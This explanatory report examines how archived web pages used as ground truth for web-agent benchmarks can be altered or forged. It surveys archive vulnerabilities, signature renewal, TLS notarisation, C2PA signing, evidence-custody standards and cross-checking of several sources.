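The page that visitors see can change even if the archive's files don't. In *Rewriting History*, Lerner, Kohno and Roesner (2017) identified three weaknesses in the Wayback Machine. Some archived pages still loaded parts from the live web. The archive served parts from different sites from its own address, so browsers no longer kept them separate and they could interfere with one another. If a part was missing from the archive, the owner of its original address could supply a new version years later.

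To demonstrate this, the researchers bought a lapsed domain that the Reuters homepage had used in 2011. This let them replace a headline and a picture on the archived homepage for everyone who opened it. They undid the change after confirming that it worked. Of 2,692 sites that had been in the top 500, 73% had archived copies with at least one of the three weaknesses, as did 80% of a sample of 7,000 sites from the top million. The risk to any one page is lower than these percentages, because usually only the owners of particular domains can exploit the weakness. Of 840 archived addresses cited in US legal documents, 57 could be changed through live content. The researchers had no reason to think that anyone had altered those pages, but this is hard to rule out because an attacker can undo such a change afterwards.

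The Wayback Machine has since told browsers not to load content from outside the archive. It also shows visitors when it captured each part of a page, which helps an expert spot a part captured much later than the page itself.

These measures don't necessarily stop a site owner who plans ahead. Kirchner, Tsoukaladelis and colleagues (2025), in *The Power to Never Be Wrong*, tested eight archives using their own websites and could change the appearance of past snapshots in seven. Code in the snapshot fetches new content whenever somebody opens it, while the archived file stays the same (TU Braunschweig, *Memories at risk*, 2025). A hash of that file would still match. The team could also recognise visits from all eight archives, so a site could show an archive a different page from the one people see.

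Perma.cc, an archive run by Harvard's library, has released fixes. Kirchner and colleagues recommend that archives restrict outside content on every page of their own sites, give snapshots unpredictable addresses, and send their crawlers from several networks so that websites can't easily recognise them. A tester with a saved copy can defend it more easily by opening it offline and comparing it with a screenshot hashed on the day of capture.

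### When the archive alters the page

Archive.today was the only one of the eight archives where site owners couldn't change past snapshots, because it stores the finished page without running code. That doesn't protect snapshots from the archive's operator, whose identity is unknown. *Difficulties in timestamping archived web pages* (2017) illustrated this danger with an invented private archive that altered the NASA page between two visits.

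On 18 February 2026, evidence emerged that the operator of archive.today had altered some archived pages, replacing one of the operator's aliases with the name of a blog's owner (Mitchsavl, 2026, *English Wikipedia deprecates archive.today after DDoS against blog, altered content*). Wikipedia's editors were already debating whether to stop using the archive, which had added code to its CAPTCHA page that used visitors' browsers to flood the same small blog with requests. Tom's Hardware names the blog's owner as Jani Patokallio and reports that the altered snapshots were of another person's blog post. According to heise online's *Hundreds of thousands of links*, the evidence suggests that the operator wanted to discredit Patokallio.

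The English Wikipedia had used archive.today almost 690,000 times, and many editors had opposed a ban because some sources survived only there. The community nevertheless decided on 20 February to stop using the archive, remove the links and eventually block new ones. The French Wikipedia also blocked it. An administrator declined to block it on all Wikimedia projects because one Wikipedia's decision wasn't enough.

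The known changes concern a single dispute, and one editor objected that they don't show how the archive treats its other pages. The objection is fair, but readers can't easily tell which pages are intact. A hash that someone else recorded before the change would have revealed it, though only a second copy could show the original wording. Aturban, Alam and colleagues had stored their hashes in four archives, including archive.today under its address archive.is. Their method could still work if one archive were dishonest, because anyone can compare its records with those in the other three.

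### Old signatures and how to renew them

A timestamp depends on a signature, and signatures become easier to forge as computers and methods improve. Many authorities have signed with RSA, which is secure only while it is hard to split a very large number into its two prime factors. Anyone who finds the factors can sign as the authority with any date, so a forger could write a false page today and give it a timestamp from 2010.

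In 2020, researchers factored RSA-250, an 829-bit challenge number. Cryptographers have long warned that well-funded organisations could probably break 1,024-bit keys too.

By the standard formula for the fastest published method on ordinary computers, factoring a 1,024-bit number takes roughly 200 times as much work as factoring an 829-bit one, and factoring a 2,048-bit number takes about a billion times as much work as factoring a 1,024-bit one. US standards have ruled out 1,024-bit keys for new signatures since the end of 2013. The timestamps most clearly at risk are therefore older ones that nobody has renewed, and few tests of web agents rely on evidence that old.

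Longer keys may not stay safe either. A large enough quantum computer would break RSA at any practical key size, along with signatures based on elliptic curves. The US standards agency NIST and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre therefore advise organisations to move to post-quantum methods, designed to resist such computers.

The new methods also carry some risk because researchers have had less time to look for weaknesses in them. The US signature standard ML-DSA relies on the difficulty of certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Another US standard, SLH-DSA, relies only on hashes, so a weakness in lattice methods wouldn't affect it.

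An archive can keep a timestamp useful by renewing it before anyone can forge its signature. Suppose a page has a timestamp token from 2012, signed with a 1,024-bit key. In 2020, the archive sends a hash of the page and the token to another authority, which signs the hash with a stronger key. The new token shows that the old one existed in 2020, so the old one can't be a forgery made in 2026. Before the second key becomes weak, the archive can add a third token with a post-quantum signature. Renewing the 2012 token for the first time today would prove much less, because the new authority can't verify that the old token is genuine.

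If the hash function becomes weak, the archive needs the original files so that it can hash them again with a stronger one. Hashes should hold up better than RSA against quantum computers, because the best known general quantum attack would still need about 2¹²⁸ steps to find a file that matches a given SHA-256 value. An entry in a public log can therefore remain good evidence after its signatures have failed, if independent people saved the log's root in time.

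### Do benchmarks publish hashes?

There seems to be no survey of how many benchmarks publish hashes of their evidence, but at least one recent project records them. *WebAnything* (Xie, Cai and colleagues, 2026) automatically rebuilds real websites as local copies for training and testing agents. The project copied 244 sites and stored hashes of the screenshots with the paper's supplementary materials. It also kept SHA-256 hashes of the training data and of the settings for training and evaluation.

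The hashes helped with ordinary quality control. Two homepage screenshots, for Cohere and United Airlines, had the same hash because both were blank. In another case, the program that built a site reported no broken images, but an independent checker found some. Their hashes matched, which showed that both had examined the same version and that the builder had probably missed a real fault. But only three of 229 pairs of reports had matching hashes that were clearly computed by the same method, so keeping hashes is of limited use unless everyone computes them the same way.

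The WebAnything paper describes its hashes as archived or preserved. They can expose tampering by the team only if people outside the team have copies of the hashes.

Hashes would take little space to publish, even for a large collection. A single Merkle root could cover all of the roughly 20.1 million news pages in FABench's archive, and proving that one page belongs to the archive would take about 25 hashes, or 800 bytes. Anyone who rebuilt the archive from Common Crawl could check that they had the same pages, and FABench wouldn't have to redistribute copyrighted text.

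The best time to publish a hash is right after capture, before anyone knows how the agents performed. Even then, a tester could edit the page before hashing it, and the edited version would pass every later check.

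## Showing where a copy came from and whether to believe it

Suppose a developer publishes a saved hotel page that shows a room at $120, along with a hash from the day of the test. Anyone who relies on the page is accepting three separate claims:

- The copy has integrity: nobody has changed the file since the developer hashed it.
- The copy is authentic: the hotel's site really sent this page.
- The content is true: a guest could book the room for $120.

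The hash supports only the claim of integrity, that the page hasn't changed since it was hashed. The developer could have made up the page before hashing it, and even an authentic page can show a rate that the hotel would never honour.

### Why a secure connection convinces only the person who made it

Most websites use TLS, the security protocol behind addresses that begin with "https". When a browser connects, the site proves its identity with a digital signature. The browser and the site then agree on a secret key and use it to encrypt and authenticate everything they send. If a page arrives with a valid authentication code, it must have come from the site, because only the site and the browser have the key.

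A user's record of a TLS connection can't prove to other people that a page came from the site. *DECO* (Zhang, Maram and colleagues, 2019) explains that the user's computer has the same key as the site, so it could produce a page with any price and a valid authentication code. The site signs only the start of the connection, not the page. TLSNotary's *Zero-knowledge ≠ trustless* (2026) therefore compares such a record to a screenshot, which anyone could have edited.

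Websites could prove where a copy came from by signing every page they send. Webrecorder's *WACZ Signing and Verification* mentions one such proposal, signed exchanges, which works only if sites adopt a new protocol. Otherwise, somebody else has to make the copy or witness the connection while it is happening, because no later calculation can prove what the site sent.

### Copies signed by whoever made them

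The simplest solution is to have a trusted service save the page. Webrecorder, which makes web archiving software, specifies how such a service can sign a WACZ file. The service hashes the file's list of hashes and signs the result with a key tied to its web domain. A timestamping authority then signs that signature. A reader checks the hashes, the signatures and whether the stated creation time is within ten minutes of the timestamp.

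A signed copy shows which service made it and roughly when. It doesn't show that the service saved the page faithfully, and the specification explicitly makes no guarantee about what the web server sent. A dishonest service could edit a page and then sign it. This is a realistic worry, because archive.today's operator altered stored pages.

In 2023, the Associated Press published a news article with an embedded copy of a tweet that Starling Lab, a research group at Stanford, had captured and signed. Webrecorder's *An update on the WACZ format* (2023) calls this use experimental. US lawyers more often rely on the Internet Archive's reputation. According to LexisNexis (2019), the archive charged $250 per request for a signed statement that its records were authentic, plus $20 or $30 for each address and $100 for notarisation. The archive urged lawyers to try first to get the other side to accept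 the records without a signed statement.

Asking several unrelated services to save the same page reduces the need to trust any one of them. If three copies from the same minute all show $120, a forger would have needed the help of all three services. But a hotel site may show different prices to visitors in different countries, so honest copies can disagree. The site may also recognise archives, as Kirchner and colleagues did, and send them all the same false page. No web-agent benchmark seems to routinely collect several independent captures.

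### A witness inside the connection

DECO and TLSNotary let a second party take part in a connection without any change to the website. In DECO, the process has four steps:

1. The user and a verifier set up the connection together. The website sees one ordinary visitor, but the user and the verifier each hold only part of the key that authenticates data.
2. They jointly compute the authentication code for the user's request, so the website accepts it.
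3. The user receives the reply and commits to it, which means sending the verifier a value that fixes the reply's content.
4. The verifier then hands over its part of the key. The user can now check the reply, but it is too late to forge a different one.

The user can later reveal one part of the page, such as the price, while keeping an account number hidden. But the user could then cheat by revealing "$120" from an advertisement for another hotel on the same page, so they also have to prove where on the page the text appeared.

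In Zhang and colleagues' tests over a long-distance network, setting up the connection took 2.85 seconds and the request took 2.52 seconds. Proofs that hid private data took another 3 to 13 seconds, but a public hotel page wouldn't need them.

A verifier who takes part in the connection doesn't have to trust the user, but everyone else has to trust the verifier, because the verifier and the user could have invented the whole exchange together. In TLSNotary, a verifier who stands in for others is called a notary. The notary signs a statement about the connection, and anyone can check the signature later, but they can't check whether the notary was honest. A reader who doubts a single notary can require signed statements from several.

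This method could suit a benchmark that lets developers run their own agents. The maintainers could act as the verifier, so that a developer couldn't forge the pages its agent received. Readers of the leaderboard would still have to trust the maintainers. *VET Your Agent* (2025) applies the same method to AI agents by having a notary sign a commitment to the data that the agent's side exchanged with a web service. But a developer could open a second, witnessed connection just to get a convenient page, so the rules would have to require that all of the agent's web traffic pass through witnessed connections.

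TLSNotary also has a faster method, in which the verifier relays the encrypted traffic and checks a proof afterwards. TLSNotary's *Proxy Mode* warns that an attacker can fool the verifier by diverting its connection to an impostor site.

These tools are still at an early stage. PSE, the Ethereum research group that develops TLSNotary, planned a production-ready version for the second half of 2026, according to its roadmap. The roadmap also listed work on TLS 1.3, the newest version of the protocol, as paused.

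### Content that its publisher signs

A publisher can also vouch for its own content using a standard maintained by the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Adobe, Google and the BBC. Software adds a signed block of data, called a manifest, to a file. The manifest contains a hash of the content and statements about how it was made and edited. If the protected content changes, it no longer matches the hash.

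According to *Frequently Asked Questions on C2PA Content Credentials* (2026) by IPTC, a news industry standards body, the camera or program signs the manifest, and a publisher can add its identity with a second certificate. The second certificate costs from a few hundred to a few thousand dollars a year. France Télévisions, for example, signs its daily news broadcasts.

Few images on the web carry such signatures. IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* reports that IPTC's crawler had found manifests in 15 of 6,845 images (0.22%) by July 2026. Six were signed with OpenAI's certificate, four with IPTC's, three with Adobe's and two with Canva's. None was signed with a news outlet's own certificate, though the crawler didn't look for the separate publisher signatures.

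Web tasks depend more on text than on images. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026) notes that C2PA signatures worked only for limited kinds of text, such as Office documents and PDF files. According to PyPI's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors*, version 2.4 of the standard, from April 2026, defines ways to sign plain text and HTML. But a booking site generates its price pages as people request them, so it would have to sign each one. IPTC's list of current users includes broadcasters, camera makers and AI companies, but no booking sites.

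Security researchers disagree with the standard's supporters about how reliable the signatures are. Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, examined versions 2.2 to 2.4 and found several weaknesses:

- An attacker can replace a file's timestamp without detection, because the signed data doesn't refer to it.
- Programs that check signatures don't have to ask whether someone has revoked the signer's certificate. After a photographer used a Nikon camera to sign an AI-generated image, Nikon revoked the certificate. Months later, one approved program still reported the signature as valid, while another reported it as invalid.
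- Some signatures stop working. An image from Arizona's secretary of state passed the check in January 2025 but failed a year later, although nobody had changed the file.

IPTC says that newer versions have fixed the early problems, for example by requiring secure timestamps. Requiring timestamps doesn't answer the complaint about them, because an attacker can replace a required timestamp as easily as an optional one. Golaszewski and colleagues report that version 2.3 adopted some of their suggestions but version 2.4 addressed none of their remaining concerns. Their demonstrations are stronger evidence than IPTC's general assurance, so for now a tester shouldn't rely on a C2PA signature alone to date a page.

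| Method | Whom a reader has to trust | How far people use it |
|---|---|---|
| Signed capture | The capturing service | Experimental use in news; lawyers more often use ordinary Internet Archive copies |
| Several independent captures | Most of the services, and the site not to single them out | No known routine use in tests of web agents |
| TLSNotary or DECO | The notary, unless the reader was the verifier | Early stage |
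| C2PA | The signer, and the program that checks the signature | 0.22% of images in IPTC's sample |

### What investigators and courts require

Police, human rights investigators and courts have long needed to show where digital evidence came from. Much of what their standards require also applies to benchmarks, though the standards don't cover them explicitly.

ISO/IEC (2012) describes its standard 27037 as guidance on identifying, collecting, acquiring and preserving digital evidence. Under the standard, the chain of custody should record who had access to the evidence, when and where, and any unavoidable changes, with the reason and the person responsible. The 2012 text is still in force, though the British standards body, BSI, lists it as under review (*BS EN ISO/IEC 27037:2016*, 2012).

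NIST's Special Publication 800-86, a 2006 US guide to investigating computer incidents, divides the work into collection, examination, analysis and reporting. It recommends using hashes to confirm that copies match the originals.

The Berkeley Protocol is closest to web tasks because it covers investigations that use public online material. The UN human rights office and the University of California, Berkeley, released it in 2020 and published the final version in 2022. It tells investigators to save a page's address, code, full appearance, embedded media and context. It also tells them to record who collected the page, when, and from which network address, and to compute a hash.

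To authenticate an item in US federal court under Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a party needs only enough evidence for a reasonable juror to find that the item is what the party says it is. Since December 2017, Rules 902(13) and 902(14) have let a qualified person provide this evidence in a written certificate instead of appearing in court. Rule 902(13) covers records generated by an electronic process, such as a website's contents. Rule 902(14) covers copies of data, which experts usually authenticate by comparing hashes.

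Joseph's *Self-Authentication of Electronic Evidence* explains what a certificate for a web page should contain. The person certifying the page should state their qualifications and the steps they took, for example that they typed the address, looked at the page and made a printout that accurately shows what they saw. Merely asserting that the printout is genuine isn't enough. Even a good certificate establishes only authenticity, so the other side can still argue that the page's content is wrong or inadmissible.

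The judiciary's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) decided in May not to propose changes to Rule 901 for deepfakes, partly because few courts had encountered them. In a survey of judges, only 15 reported having dealt with the issue. However, the committee is keeping a draft ready that would require a party calling an item an AI fabrication to first present evidence of this. The party offering the item would then have to show that it is more likely than not authentic.

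Benchmark maintainers could handle objections to their stored pages in the same way. They wouldn't have to defend every page against vague suspicion, but they would need to provide stronger proof if someone raised a specific reason for doubt, such as a second copy with a different price.

### A record for one benchmark answer

Suppose a task asks what the Harbour Lane Hotel, an invented hotel in New York, charges for two adults from 20 to 22 November 2026. The stored answer is $120 a night. A record for that answer could look like this:

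| Field | Entry | What it helps to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Address | The hotel's page on booking.example, with the dates, two adults and US dollars set in the address | Which page and search settings produced the price |
| Time | 10 November 2026, 14:05:12 UTC, with a timestamp from 14:05:40 | Whether the copy dates from before or after a price change |
| Capture tool | Version 3.1 of the benchmark's recorder, using a full browser, logged out, in English | Whether the recorder could have missed something |
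| Place of capture | A server in New Jersey, with its network address | Whether the site showed a regional price |
| Hash | SHA-256 of the WARC file, beginning 7c41e09b, also in a public log | Whether anyone has changed the file |
| Custodian | The benchmark's maintainers until 14:20, then a university library | Who could have replaced or edited the file |
| Later changes | On 2 December, the library made a public copy without a guest's name and gave it a new hash. It kept the original. | Why the public copy has a different hash |

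Suppose a developer objects because its agent answered $135 and failed. The agent ran in London at 14:40. The record shows that the stored copy came from New Jersey 35 minutes earlier, so a regional price or a price change could explain the difference without any forgery. To find out which explanation is right, the maintainers would need a similar record of the page the agent received.

A program should fill in most of the record during the capture, because people forget details and may misremember them in their own favor. The maintainers can hash the record together with the page, so that nobody can change the time or place unnoticed. They should add later changes as new, dated entries. The library's copy helps only if the maintainers can't edit it.

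### A genuine map with a false front line

The Myrnohrad bet shows that an authentic copy can contain false information. The Institute for the Study of War's own site showed a false Russian advance on its map. A signed capture of the map would have been authentic, and a notary inside the connection could have confirmed every byte, but neither check would have revealed that the advance was false.

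A proof of origin can be valid even when the content is false, because it only shows where the content came from. In their formal model of DECO, Zhang and colleagues explicitly assume that the server is honest and treat its reply as the ground truth.

A publisher's signature might have helped, depending on what it certified. If the institute had signed only its finished daily maps, with a key that individual mapmakers couldn't use, the unauthorised edit would have had no valid signature, and a checker that required one would have waited for the finished map. If the website had signed every version automatically, it would have signed the false one too. A tester who relies on signed content therefore needs to know whether the signature shows that editors approved the content or only that the publisher's server sent it.

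### Comparing several sources

To check whether a page is true, a tester has to compare it with something else. Suppose three sources each have a 2% chance of being false, independently of one another, and the tester accepts what at least two of them show. The chance that at least two are false is:

*3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³ ≈ 0.0012*

The majority is therefore wrong in about 1 case in 845, compared with 1 in 50 for a single source. The true rate may be even lower, because two sources that make independent mistakes about a number will rarely give the same wrong number. If their wrong numbers differ, there is no majority, and the tester knows that something needs checking.

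But if all three sources copied the same article, the chance of error is again 2%. In the next table, all three share one origin in some cases and are independent in the rest.

| Share of cases in which all three copy one origin | Chance that the majority is false |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.12% |
| 10% | 0.31% |
| 50% | 1.06% |
| 100% | 2.00% |

Copying in a tenth of cases makes errors more than twice as common. Testers should therefore find out how each source got its information before counting it. Identical wording or a shared unusual mistake is a sign of copying. A government register and a museum's own website are probably more independent of each other than three travel guides are.

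A tester who wants more certainty can accept an answer only if all three sources agree. If the sources are independent, all three would be false in about 8 cases in a million. But at least one would be false in about 59 of every 1,000 cases, and someone would have to look into each of those. That is manageable for a small benchmark but a lot of work for a large training set.

These calculations assume that errors are accidental. A tamperer who knows that the majority of three sources decides the answer will attack the two that are easiest to change, so the rule is only as secure as the second-weakest source. It would still have been better than settling the Myrnohrad bet on one map, as Polymarket did.

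Some questions, such as which hotel is cheapest on TripAdvisor, can be answered from only one source. Comparing captures of that listing from three archives can reveal that one archive altered its copy, but not that the listed rate was false. A tester who wants to compare sources has to ask about the hotel's real price instead, and then decide what to do when the hotel's website and TripAdvisor show different prices only because they treat fees differently.

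### How blockchain contracts get their data

The same difficulty affects smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that pay out automatically when a condition is met. A smart contract can't open a web page, so it depends on a data service called an oracle to report what happened. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a contract could query several independently run oracles and require a majority to agree. According to TLSNotary, some services also make their operators deposit money that they lose if they misbehave.

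Both measures protect against dishonest oracles, but not against a false source. If ten honest oracles had read the Myrnohrad map at the wrong moment, all ten would have reported the same false advance. The contract needs independent sources as well as independent oracles, and even several sources may not be enough. Traders seem to have moved the result of Polymarket's Bitcoin contract even though it averaged prices from several exchanges, perhaps partly because prices on different exchanges follow one another.

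Data services also need a way to settle disputes. Polymarket has settled many of its markets through UMA, a service that lets someone propose an outcome and put up a deposit. Anyone who disagrees has a set time to put up their own deposit, and if the dispute continues, holders of UMA's digital tokens vote. In March 2025, such a vote settled a market on a minerals deal between Ukraine and the United States as "yes", although the two governments had not yet signed one.

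The outcome depended on a disagreement about whether the events met the wording of the bet, not on a forged page, so no proof of origin could have decided it. Votes are also weighted by tokens, so one large holder can count as much as many small ones. A majority of tokens is therefore much weaker evidence than a majority of independent people.

Benchmark maintainers could still use the period for objections by publishing the stored answers and their records after a test and giving developers two weeks to object before making the scores final. Developers whose agents failed would have a reason to look for errors, as losing bettors do. People without a stake in the result should decide the disputes. This works best for tests that won't reuse the same questions, because later agents could find the published answers.

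### How much proof is worth paying for

For a leaderboard, maintainers can save each page automatically, fill in the record and publish the hashes with little effort. They need more laborious checks only for answers that somebody disputes or that decide the ranking. When the best agents fail only a handful of tasks, as on WebVoyager, two or three wrong verdicts can matter, so it makes sense to compare sources for those tasks first. If the maintainers also compete, it makes sense to have an outsider keep the copies.

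Training involves far more pages. At DECO's 5.4 seconds each, witnessing the 73.2 million searches and page requests that Qu and colleagues made would take over 12 years of connection time, though many connections could run at once. This would rarely be worthwhile, because usually only the developer relies on the rewards, and it can trust its own recorder. The developer should keep the records where the agent can't edit them and focus on checking whether the ground truth is correct. If 2% of the answers are false, a random sample of 150 has about a 95% chance of including at least one false answer.

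Proof of origin matters most when people outside the company have to act on the result, for example when a regulator decides whether an agent is safe enough to make payments without supervision. The developer may have a lot to gain from a good score, and a wrong decision can do irreversible harm. In such cases, an outside evaluator should run the test or act as the verifier, keep the copies, and compare sources for every answer the decision depends on. If there are 200 such answers, at 15 minutes each, this takes 50 hours. The evaluator should first check that the tasks resemble the payments the agent will make, because even perfect records of an irrelevant test wouldn't make the decision safer.
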